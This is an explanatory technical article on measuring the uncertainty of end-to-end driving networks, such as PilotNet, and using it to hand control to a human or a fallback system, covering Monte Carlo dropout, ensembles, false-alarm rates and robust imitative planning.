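# Uncertainty of end-to-end driving policies as a trigger for human takeover

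## End-to-end driving and the idea of handing back control

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that takes in images from a car's cameras, often with other sensor data, and outputs a steering command or a path for the car to follow. Engineers train the whole network together on examples of driving. The older design for automated cars divides the work among separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control, each with its own technical goal. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the move away from that design to mismatches between the programs. A perception program can do well on its own test and still give the planner information of little use. Training everything together removes that mismatch, but when the network fails, engineers can find it harder to tell which part went wrong.

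One proposal for making such policies safer is to measure the uncertainty of the network's output as the car drives, and to give control to a person or a simpler automatic system when it rises. Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tried this in a driving simulator, using an uncertainty threshold to decide when to alert the operator. The proposal assumes that a measurable signal precedes the network's failures, and that the person or backup system can act on it in time.

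### Learning to steer from a human driver

PilotNet, a research system from the chip maker NVIDIA, is the usual example of an end-to-end policy. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) described its first version, then called DAVE-2. Cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a person drove, and a computer stored the driver's steering command with each image. The team wrote the command as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r is infinite on a straight road, while 1/r passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns.

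About 72 hours of driving went into the collection. Training then adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 parameters to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

error = average over all images of (network's command − driver's command)²

The network learned to detect the outline of the road from the steering signal alone, without labelled lane markings or road edges. Training a system to copy recorded expert behaviour is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, a direct fit to the expert's actions, is called behaviour cloning. The car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive between two New Jersey towns, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

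A later version of PilotNet outputs a trajectory instead of a steering angle. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, give three reasons for the change. The same steering angle produces different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope of the road; a single angle gives no information about where the car is heading next; and a steering angle is hard to combine with the output of a separate obstacle detector. The training labels for the trajectory are 100 points in space, one metre apart, and an independent controller steers the car along the predicted trajectory.

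*AppleVLM* (2026) still distinguishes models that output control actions from models that output waypoints for a controller to follow, but according to Guan and colleagues, trajectories have become the dominant output in end-to-end research. A planned path has a safety advantage because a second program can check it for collisions or for leaving the drivable area before the car moves. However, uncertainty is harder to measure because it now applies to a whole curve instead of one number.

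### How small errors grow

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a network will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. A driving policy breaks this assumption because each of its steering commands changes the next image. Human drivers mostly keep near the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few views from anywhere else. A slight steering error moves the car towards positions that are rare in the recordings, where the network's next command is likely to be worse. The difference between the situations a policy encounters and those in its training data is called distribution shift, or "covariate shift" in many papers.

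Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a formula for the worst case. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in situations the expert visited, and its errors do no lasting harm, the expected number of mistakes over T steps is Tε. But if the first error takes the car into unfamiliar territory where every later step is also a mistake, the expected number is at most T²ε, because each of the T steps has at most a chance ε of being that first error, which leads to at most T mistakes. With ten decisions a second for 30 seconds and an error rate of one in ten thousand, the expected number of mistakes is 0.03 in the first case and at most 9 in the second.

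The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some control problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the number of steps, relative to the error achievable on the expert's own data, even when the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof constructs special hard cases and does not show that lane keeping is one of them. They also found that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough, and that in simulation the error grew less when the policy committed to several actions at once.

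Bojarski and colleagues, who designed PilotNet, wrote in 2016 that human driving data alone was "not sufficient" because the car would slowly drift off the road. They added images shifted and rotated to look as though the car had strayed, each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. The recovery a network learns can be specific to one kind of error. A small test robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off. The team suspected that its network could recover from a sideways shift but not from pointing in the wrong direction, and adding rotated images fixed the problem.

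A general remedy is the DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues. The partly trained policy drives, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the policy gets into, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. If the expert can recover quickly from the policy's errors, mistakes grow in proportion to T instead of T². Neither remedy covers unexpected changes that come from outside the policy. For a 2017 show in Las Vegas, the NVIDIA team tuned its car with recordings made on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. When the sun came out, the driving got worse, and after the fencing and banners around the course changed, the car failed to stay in its lanes until the team retrained the network on site. *DriveStack-VLA* (2026) still lists covariate shift among the weaknesses of driving models that learn by offline imitation.

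### Why an ordinary network gives no warning

A standard steering network outputs a steering command for any image, even one unlike its training data. Michelmore and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on motorway images, which still returns a steering angle for a picture of a dirt track. When PilotNet's builders gave their network a picture of a forest with no road, they found mostly noise in its first layers. The later layers turn such noise into a steering command by the same arithmetic they apply to a clear view of a lane.

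Networks that choose among classes attach a probability to each option, but that probability can be high even for an image far from anything in the training data. Michelmore and colleagues built a network of this kind that sorted steering angles into 200 narrow bins. The final step in such a network, the softmax function, rescales the bins' scores so that they add up to one. A high value means that one bin's score is well above the others. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco likewise describe deep networks as prone to errors made with high confidence in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024).

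*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states formally that in situations absent from the demonstrations, the learner has no information about what the expert would do and must act arbitrarily. A better output layer cannot remove this limit. An uncertainty measure can at best flag such situations, but it cannot determine what the expert would do, which is why the proposal needs someone else to drive.

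### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data could reduce it. A policy trained on dry roads in daylight has high epistemic uncertainty on a snowy road at night. Training it on enough recordings of snowy nights would remove most of that uncertainty.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation or the data, and more training data does not remove it. Guan and colleagues note that a car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, with no signal stopping that traffic, may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues. More recordings of the junction would only confirm that competent drivers choose differently. Training a single-output network on squared error creates a separate problem, because it pulls the output towards the average of these choices, and an action halfway between waiting and going can be worse than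 either.

Epistemic uncertainty is the more natural trigger for a takeover alarm. An alarm driven by aleatoric uncertainty could sound at every busy junction, where the person taking over would have to choose among the same options as the policy. The case is less clear for noisy sensor data, which Michelmore and colleagues also class as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, because a person may have a better view than the camera. Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among many runs of one network with random units switched off (Monte Carlo dropout) or among several separately trained networks (a deep ensemble).

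### Who can take over

The role of an uncertainty warning depends on the level of automation, commonly defined by SAE International's J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, supervises the system at all times and steps in immediately when necessary. The driver must notice trouble without waiting for an alarm, so an uncertainty warning would be an extra aid.

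At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task within the conditions it was designed for. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise, but must respond when the system issues a "request to intervene". The system keeps driving for "at least several seconds" after the request, though J3016 sets no exact figure. An uncertainty alarm would matter most at this level, because the person may be looking elsewhere until it sounds. At Level 4 the system does not need a human to take over, because it can bring the car to a stable stop itself, perhaps on the hard shoulder. The standard calls this a minimal risk condition.

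Test cars also have a safety driver, who watches the system and intervenes when needed, as in all of NVIDIA's PilotNet road tests. The safety driver does not change the system's automation level, because the level under J3016 depends on the maker's design intent. A prototype meant for Level 4 is still a Level 4 system when a trained employee supervises it, so its test records describe a far more attentive person than its eventual passengers.

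The remaining candidate is a fallback, which here means an automatic substitute for the policy, such as braking, a rule-based planner or a stored safe path. J3016 uses the word more broadly, to include the human's response. Research papers can blur the levels of automation. Grewal and colleagues place their uncertainty monitor, which either requests human intervention or triggers a fail-safe mechanism, at Level 4. Under SAE International's definitions, a system that relies on the human response, even occasionally, is Level 3.

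The standard ties requests to intervene to either a system failure or an exit from the design conditions. Distribution shift can occur without either. For example, new banners beside a test track don't damage any component, and a list of design conditions probably wouldn't mention them. An uncertainty measure is attractive because it might detect such a shift.

### From measurement to rescue

A working takeover system is a chain. It needs a measure that rises when the policy is in trouble and a rule that turns the measure into an alarm. The alarm must then come early enough, and whoever receives it must be able to handle the situation. The time between the alarm and the crash or other failure it warns of is the lead time, and the condition for success is:

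lead time > response time + time the rescue manoeuvre needs

All three have to be measured against the same crash time, which is easy to get wrong. Lead time counts down to the crash that would happen if nobody acted, so the manoeuvre's share is the time between the last moment it can begin and still prevent that crash, and the crash itself. Suppose a car at 100 km/h is heading for a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7 m/s². Stopping takes about four seconds but only 55 metres, which the car would cover in two seconds without braking. Braking must therefore begin two seconds before the would-be impact, and an alarm with four seconds of lead time leaves two for the response. A gentle drift out of lane may need only a small correction.

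A fallback system can start almost at once, but a person who has looked away must first understand the scene. When Bojarski and colleagues calculated how much of the time PilotNet drove by itself in simulation, they assumed that each human intervention took six seconds, which covered retaking control, re-centring the car and switching the system back on. That figure is not a measurement of how fast a driver reacts.

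### Counting hits and false alarms

An alarm can be early and still be useless if it sounds all the time. Suppose engineers cut about 28 hours of driving into 10,000 stretches of ten seconds and note for each whether the alarm sounded and whether a failure followed. The counts here are invented:

| | Failure followed | No failure followed |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 495 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,405 |

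The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of failures that the alarm caught (80 of 100, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of uneventful stretches in which the alarm sounded (495 of 9,900, or 5%). Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure (80 of 575, or about 14%). This alarm sounds falsely about 18 times per hour of driving.

All of these figures depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. An alarm that sounds at random gives a diagonal line with an area of 0.5 beneath it, and a perfect alarm gives an area of 1.

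The ROC curve doesn't show how rare failures are, which matters a great deal for driving. Bojarski and colleagues report that early PilotNet needed a human takeover about every 10 km on a New Jersey motorway, and that by 2020 the best version averaged about 500 km between takeovers on motorways. At a steady 100 km/h, those distances are 36 and 1,800 ten-second stretches of driving. With a false positive rate of 5% per stretch, a driver of the early version would get about two false alarms for every real failure. With the better policy and an equally good alarm, the driver would get about 90, even though the ROC curve would be the same.

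## How uncertainty is measured in a steering network

A takeover alarm compares the network's uncertainty with a threshold. This uncertainty can be measured by how much the outputs of different versions of the network vary for the same camera image. The methods differ mainly in how they produce the versions.

### Monte Carlo dropout step by step

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to fit noise in the training data. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to estimate uncertainty by leaving it on.

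Michelmore and colleagues applied this to a modified PilotNet in 2018. For each camera image, their program did the following:

1. It made T copies of the image. They set T to 128, the size of one processing batch.
2. It ran every copy through the network with dropout still on. Each copy met a different random selection of switched-off units, so the outputs differed.
3. It combined the T outputs into one steering command.
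4. It calculated the spread of the outputs and recorded that as the uncertainty.

The steering network had dropout after every layer except the first and last, at a rate of 5%, meaning that each unit had a 5% chance of being switched off. Some papers use p for that chance and others for the chance of keeping the unit, so their figures need careful reading.

For a network that outputs a single steering value y, the command is the average over the passes, and the uncertainty is the predictive variance:

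command ȳ = (1/T) × Σ y_t

predictive variance = 1/τ + (1/T) × Σ y_t² − ȳ²

Suppose five passes give steering angles of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 degrees. The command is their average, 3 degrees. The average of their squares is 9.8, and subtracting 3² leaves a variance of 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.9 degrees.

The remaining term, 1/τ, represents noise in the data and is the same for every image. In the 2018 study, τ was 0.00328, so 1/τ was about 305, while the square of the network's typical error on test images was about 0.01. The constant need not affect when an alarm triggers, because it raises every image's score equally and the threshold can be raised by the same amount. But it is too large for the total to serve as an estimate of how far off the steering might be.

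### Measures for a network that chooses among classes

The 200 steering bins of the same team's other network were each a quarter of a degree wide. Each pass gives a probability for every bin, so one image produces a table of 128 rows and 200 columns. Write p_t(c) for the probability that pass t gives to class c, and p̄(c) for the average of that probability over all passes. The team calculated three measures:

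variation ratio = 1 − (number of passes whose top class is the most common top class) / T

predictive entropy = − Σ p̄(c) × log p̄(c), summed over classes

mutual information = predictive entropy − average over passes of [− Σ p_t(c) × log p_t(c)]

Predictive entropy is zero when all the probability is on one class and highest when every class is equally likely, at 1.10 for three classes and 5.30 for 200 (with natural logarithms). It rises when individual passes spread probability across several classes, and also when each pass puts most of its probability on one class but that class differs between passes. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes, leaving only the differences between them. It is therefore the closest of these measures to epistemic uncertainty, and it was also the best predictor of simulated crashes among those the team tried.

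An example with three classes shows the difference between predictive entropy and mutual information. A car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road and can steer left (−20 degrees), straight (0) or right (+20). Suppose first that every pass gives the probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5). Their average is the same, so the predictive entropy is −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5) = 0.69. Each pass alone also has an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. Every pass gives the same even split between left and right, as it should if the training drivers went left half the time and right half the time.

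Now suppose half the passes give (1, 0, 0) and the other half give (0, 0, 1). The average has not changed, so the predictive entropy is still 0.69. But each pass puts all its probability on one outcome and has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69.

| Output of the passes | Average angle | Variation ratio | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0° | depends on how ties break | 0.69 | 0 |
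| Half (1, 0, 0), half (0, 0, 1) | 0° | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half (0.9, 0, 0.1), half (0.1, 0, 0.9) | 0° | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| All (0, 1, 0) | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average angle is zero in every row, so a controller that steers by the average drives straight at the obstacle. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019) cite this situation as a reason to measure uncertainty in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*. Both of the Oxford group's studies avoid the problem in their classification networks by choosing the steering class that is most common or most likely.

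A network with a single steering output cannot represent both choices. If human drivers went around the obstacle equally often on each side, every forward pass gives roughly zero degrees, the average of their choices. The predictive variance is then close to zero, so it gives no warning that the car is heading for the obstacle. The variance rises only if some forward passes steer left and others right. The class measures can also miss errors. As the bottom row of the table shows, they are all zero whenever the forward passes agree with certainty, even if they are all wrong.

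The class measures also don't depend on how far apart the predicted classes are. If half the passes predict 5 degrees and half predict 5.25, the entropy and mutual information are the same as if half predicted −20 and half +20. Predictive variance does distinguish the two cases. This difference matters in practice with 200 bins. The 2018 network picked the exact bin only 67% of the time, and many of its misses were only a few bins away, which may not affect the car's safety.

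In 2019 Michelmore and colleagues added a measure that takes distance into account, which they call real-time decision confidence. It is the probability that a randomly sampled version of the network gives a command within a chosen distance ε of the command the car is about to follow. A low value can mean a wide spread, or two separate clusters with the chosen command far from the larger one. Because the measure is a simple proportion, a standard bound gives the number of samples n it needs:

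n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Here θ is the largest acceptable error and γ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Estimating the true proportion to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 samples. With 128 samples, the guaranteed margin at the same confidence is about 0.12. The guarantee covers only how closely the estimate matches the full set of possible dropout networks, not whether that set is a sensible one.

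### Where the different versions come from

The theory behind these samples is Bayesian. A Bayesian treatment of a network starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of its weights and updates it with the training data. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives most of its probability to settings that fit the recorded driving well. These settings should give similar commands on images like those in the recordings, but their commands may differ widely on unfamiliar images. The posterior should narrow with more data. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a network of useful size, so every practical method approximates it. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout can count as one such approximation.

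**Spatial dropout** switches off whole feature maps at random instead of individual units. The early layers of an image network produce these maps, which are grids in which each unit responds to the same pattern at a different place in the image. Neighbouring units in a map carry much the same information, so switching off scattered units removes little of it. Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018) used spatial dropout in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*. They trained a network on more than seven hours of driving in a full-size Toyota Prius, across many kinds of road and weather. Like PilotNet, the network output the inverse turning radius. The dropout rate was 10% in the image layers and 50% in the later ones.

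Training converged faster with spatial dropout than with ordinary dropout. Spatial dropout also had a lower ratio of the network's error to its predicted variance, 1.74 compared with 2.67. This ratio is high when the network is wrong but predicts little variance. A lower ratio is better, but a method can also lower it by predicting more variance everywhere, so this result alone does not show that the variance was higher where the network was wrong.

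A **deep ensemble** is a set of separately trained networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell recommend five networks, each starting from different random weights and trained on the full training set in a different random order. Ensemble members are more commonly trained on random resamples of the data, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and the authors found that resampling made their networks worse.

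Each network in their version outputs a variance σ² of its own as well as a prediction μ. Training minimises

log(σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

so a network pays a penalty for a small σ² where its errors are large, and for a large σ² where they are small. The combined variance of M networks is

total variance = average of σ_m² + (average of μ_m² − (average of μ_m)²)

The average of σ_m² reflects noise that the networks have learned to predict, and the part in brackets measures how much their predictions differ. If three networks predict 1, 3 and 5 degrees, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. On a small test problem, this method gave better uncertainty estimates than the common shortcut of training several networks on plain squared error and taking the spread of their outputs.

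One can also describe Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), a paper on learning by trial and error, got odd uncertainty estimates from dropout and attributes them to dropout varying the network only locally, around a single trained solution. Separate training runs, by contrast, can end in quite different solutions.

**Variational inference** approximates the unknown posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to match it as closely as possible. In the "mean-field" version, each weight has its own bell curve, independent of the others, and drawing every weight from its curve gives a sample network. The weights in a real posterior depend on one another, and ignoring this tends to make the estimated uncertainty too small, as Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues note in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021).

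**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** assumes nothing about the posterior's shape. It treats the network's current weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape where weights that fit the data well lie lower, and it records the ball's position at intervals. The recorded positions would follow the true posterior exactly if the run were unlimited, but real runs are finite, and for large networks they take a great deal of computing.

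### Three methods on a roundabout

In 2019, Michelmore and colleagues compared Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car started about ten metres from a roundabout and had to take the first exit. CARLA's built-in autopilot drove the training runs, all in the "clear noon" weather setting. They then ran each controller many times in several kinds of weather and estimated the probability that the car would stay inside fixed safety boundaries.

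| Method | Estimated probability of staying within the boundaries |
|---|---|
| Variational inference, all weathers | 0.91 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, all weathers | 0.77 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, without rain | 0.87 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, with rain included | 0.58 |

The sampling error is about ±0.05. Of the dropout figures, only 0.58 is comparable with those for the other two methods, because those include rain. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it did slightly better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in dim afternoon light, but it failed badly in the rain. The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo controller varied so much from run to run that many of its paths crossed the boundary. When the variational controller failed, it mostly veered into the centre lane of the roundabout. According to the paper, retraining the dropout network in all weathers should restore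 its perfect score.

These figures measure how well each controller drives, not how well its uncertainty works as a warning. A controller whose uncertainty rose sharply several seconds before it left the road would suit the takeover proposal very well, even if it left the road in every rainy run and so scored very poorly here. The roundabout runs had no alarm and no one to respond to it. The group tested warnings in a separate experiment, in which a car stopped for an obstacle.

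The comparison is also narrower than the names of the methods suggest, because the team applied the Bayesian methods only to the last few layers. They trained the image-processing layers once and then froze them, so every sampled version of a controller received identical features from a rainy image. The spread therefore could not reflect uncertainty about how to extract features from such an image, which is surely a large part of what the network had not learned.

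### Does dropout spread measure missing knowledge?

Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that the spread from dropout need not fall as training data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should, because it depends on a dropout rate that the engineer picks. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended the calculation. They took the simplest network possible, in which K units with equal weights add up to one output, and worked out where training on squared error ends. For a large K, a dropout rate d and training data with average ȳ, their result comes to roughly

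variance ≈ d × ȳ² / (K × (1 − d))

The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and neither does the noise in the data.

A test of this used 500 units and 3,200 data points scattered around an average of 10. Raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increased the variance measured with dropout from 0.058 to 0.214. Raising the standard deviation of the data from 1 to 10 increased it only from 0.058 to 0.076. The correct variance of an estimated average, which is the variance of the data divided by the number of points, rises a hundredfold with the same change in the data, from 0.0003 to 0.03.

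Larger, non-linear networks showed the same dependence on the dropout rate. The spread also depended on small design choices. When Verdoja and Kyrki trained a network on a noisy but constant target and allowed its last layer a bias term (a fixed number added to the output), training set the weights to zero, so the bias alone produced the output. The spread vanished, although the data were as noisy as before.

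The ȳ² in the formula affects how the Prius results can be interpreted. Amini and colleagues found that variance rose on tighter turns, which were less common in their recordings, and concluded that uncertainty grew where data were scarce. But the network's output, inverse turning radius, is also larger on tighter turns, and dropout variance can grow with the size of the output regardless of the amount of data. Both explanations would produce the same graph. Recordings in which sharp turns were common and gentle turns were rare would distinguish between them, but driving on ordinary roads seldom produces such recordings.

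Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a more general version of the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). For any network architecture with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the entire training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average error, which stays the same when every example appears twice. A Bayesian calculation would count the duplicates as new evidence and give a lower uncertainty. The three authors call the result "somewhat contrived", and a sceptic could add that a second copy of the same 72 hours of driving teaches nothing. The result still shows that the method has no way to account for the amount of evidence.

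The main reply is to learn the dropout rate from the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a defect, because the network can then reduce its spread only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data. Their method adds a term to the training objective that pushes the rate towards 0.5, and divides that term by the number of training examples. The term dominates when there is little data, which keeps the rate high. As data are added, the need to fit them drives the rate down. Training can't gradually adjust dropout's strict on-off switch, so they replace it with a smooth one that takes values between 0 and 1. On points scattered around a straight line, the learned rates fell from near 0.5 with ten examples to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty also fell.

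*Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, supports this with a proof that the best dropout rate for linear models approaches zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Its results for larger networks are mixed. In one setting, the training objective favoured a rate of 0.5, although the network predicted new data better without dropout. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation in the long run, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it is for a given dataset size.

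The Oxford group's 2019 driving study used learned rates, which ended at 8 to 10%. The group's 2018 study and the Prius study used rates fixed in advance, so the objection applies fully to both. Fixed rates remain common outside driving research. For example, *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) used a rate of 12.5% because it gave the best accuracy, which is a different goal from good uncertainty estimates.

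Le Folgoc and colleagues go further and conclude that Monte Carlo dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". Each sample either keeps each trained weight or sets it to zero, so a model with ten weights has only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. In their test, none of these was the model that had generated the data, so the method gave that model a probability of zero. The 1,024 versions formed clusters because weights were kept or set to zero, not because of anything in the data.

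An alarm only needs uncertainty scores to be higher on the images where the policy is in trouble. If dropout made every score three times too large, an engineer could triple the threshold and lose nothing. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar point about another application, where dropout squeezed the mutual information into a narrow range that might be good enough for ranking inputs but not for using the values themselves. On this view, the failure of the uncertainty to shrink with more data is a flaw in the scale, and learning the dropout rates fixes a problem that hardly matters for an alarm. Each layer also has only one learned rate, which is the same whether the image shows a clear motorway or a flooded one.

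It would be a more serious problem if the spread did not rise on unfamiliar inputs. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) tested for this in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* by training small networks to reproduce a curve from 15, 50 or 150 noisy points, with a gap in the data in the middle of the range. Two reference methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network sampled with a method related to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, became much less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data. The dropout spread stayed nearly constant throughout. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the data, the dropout network made large errors in the hole, but its variance there was no higher than elsewhere.

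This contradicts a premise of the 2018 driving study, in which Michelmore and colleagues wrote that uncertainty in networks with ReLU units, a common type, increases as an input moves away from the training data. The networks in the 2025 test also used ReLU units, but they were tiny, with two layers of 32 units each for the curve. *Deep Insights* advises using very large networks because they can fit the same data in more ways and so vary more away from it. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method. Still, their results mean that a team can't assume dropout spread will rise on a snowy road because the network's training data contained no snow, and has to test this on that network with images of snowy roads.

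### When all the networks are wrong together

Djupskås and colleagues also found that pooling dropout samples from several networks with different random starts partly solved the problem. The uncertainty then widened in the gap, because the separately trained networks differed most where there were no data to make them agree. This result supports using ensembles, whose spread is not set in advance by a dropout rate.

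But members of an ensemble can also agree in situations their training data doesn't cover. Osband and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program has never received a reward, every network in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, even for situations the program has never been in. The networks then don't disagree, so the measured uncertainty is zero. Five copies of PilotNet could fail in the same way because they share the same recordings, architecture and training method. On a road where a tar seam looks like a lane edge, all five might follow the seam.

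One way to make ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs is to give each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the data. This makes the members agree on familiar inputs, but on unfamiliar ones the fixed random networks differ and tend to push the predictions apart. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure that also adds random noise to the training data provably gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The original experiments with deep networks were on reinforcement learning tasks, not driving.

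Random differences between networks can't reveal a fault in the recordings themselves. Suppose the camera was slightly crooked during all 72 hours of data collection, and a mechanic later straightens it. Every network will have learned the same steering offset from the same data, so they will all drift towards the same side of the lane and their outputs will closely agree.

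## How uncertainty is measured in a planned path

A wide spread of steering angles is a warning sign because there is roughly one correct angle at most moments on the road. If sampled versions of a network give very different angles, most of them must be wrong. This reasoning fails for planners that choose among whole paths. A car approaching a parked van can wait behind it or pull out around it, and both may be safe. If half of the sampled paths stop behind the van and half pass it, the variance of their end points is large even though none of them is wrong.

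The spread also depends on how far ahead one measures it. Suppose two sampled paths follow the same lane, one at 10 m/s and the other at 12 m/s. They are 1 metre apart half a second ahead and 4 metres apart two seconds ahead, so the variance is sixteen times as large at two seconds for the same difference in speed.

Guan and colleagues point out that a planner's distribution over paths is useful only if it ranks safe paths that suit the route above unsafe or irrelevant ones. This suggests instead measuring how much several models differ in the score they give the same path. If every model gives a high score to both waiting and passing, neither path counts as uncertain.

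### Scoring one path with several models

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces robust imitative planning, a planner built on this idea. Each of its models takes in the scene and a candidate path, and outputs the likelihood that the expert driver would have driven that path in that scene.

The model works through the path one position at a time. From the scene and the positions so far, it predicts a bell curve for the next position. The path's log-likelihood is a sum over its positions:

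log q(path) = Σ log p(next position | scene, earlier positions)

A chain of bell curves can represent several options, even though each curve has only one peak. If the first few positions lead around one side of an obstacle, the next curve can centre on that side too, so a path around either side can score better than one through the middle.

Filos and colleagues trained several of these networks as a deep ensemble, each on its own random resample of the demonstrations (a practice that made results worse for Lakshminarayanan and colleagues). The uncertainty of a path is the variance of its log-likelihood across the models:

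u(path) = variance over k of log q_k(path)

The scores in the next table are invented. A car whose training data contained no roundabouts arrives at one and has three candidate paths. Scores closer to zero are better, and a score 1 point closer to zero means the likelihood is about 2.7 times as high.

| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
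| A: across the central island | −1 | −10 | −7 | −10 | −6 | 14 |
| B: over the outer kerb | −9 | −2 | −7 | −9 | −6 | 8.7 |
| C: around the ring | −3 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −3 | 0.7 |

A planner with only model 1 drives across the island, and a planner with only model 2 mounts the kerb. The worst-case version of robust imitative planning takes the lowest score in each row and picks the path for which that score is highest, which is C. The full rule also includes the destination:

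chosen path = the path with the highest value of [lowest log q_k(path) + log-likelihood of reaching the goal]

The goal term is a bell curve around a point supplied by the navigation system. The planner starts from one path and gradually shifts its positions to raise the value in brackets, so it doesn't need a ready-made list of paths. Filos and colleagues also tried a fixed library of paths, which did noticeably worse on unfamiliar roads.

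A milder version uses the average score instead of the lowest, and it also picks path C here. The two versions can differ when only one model gives a low score. If path A had scores of −1, −1 and −6, it would beat path C on its average of −2.7 but still lose on its lowest score. Averaging likelihoods instead of log-likelihoods would change the choice. With the scores in the table, path A would average 0.12 and path C 0.07, because path A's one high likelihood outweighs its two near zero, and the car would cross the island.

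An alarm can use the variance of the models' scores for the path the planner picks. For C this variance is 0.7, so the alarm does not sound. If roadworks closed the ring and left only A and B, the worst-case rule would pick B, and the variance would be 8.7. But if all three models gave a path a score of −9, the variance would be zero, even though that score means an expert would hardly ever take the path.

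The variance also depends on the width of the bell curves. Each curve contributes −(distance from its centre)²/(2σ²) to the score, where σ is its width. Suppose two models predict positions one metre apart and the path goes through one of those positions. If σ is half a metre for both, their scores differ by 2 and the variance is 1. If σ is 10 centimetres, the scores differ by 50 and the variance is 625. A threshold tuned for one set of networks may therefore be useless for another.

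### Results on unfamiliar roads

Filos and colleagues tested the planner on CARNOVEL, a set of tasks they built in the CARLA simulator from kinds of road missing from the training data. The planners learned from demonstrations that CARLA's autopilot drove in one town, then had to handle roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right-angled. A run succeeded only if the car reached its destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

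| Planner | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, highest score | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, lowest score (worst case) | 87% | 88% | 42% |

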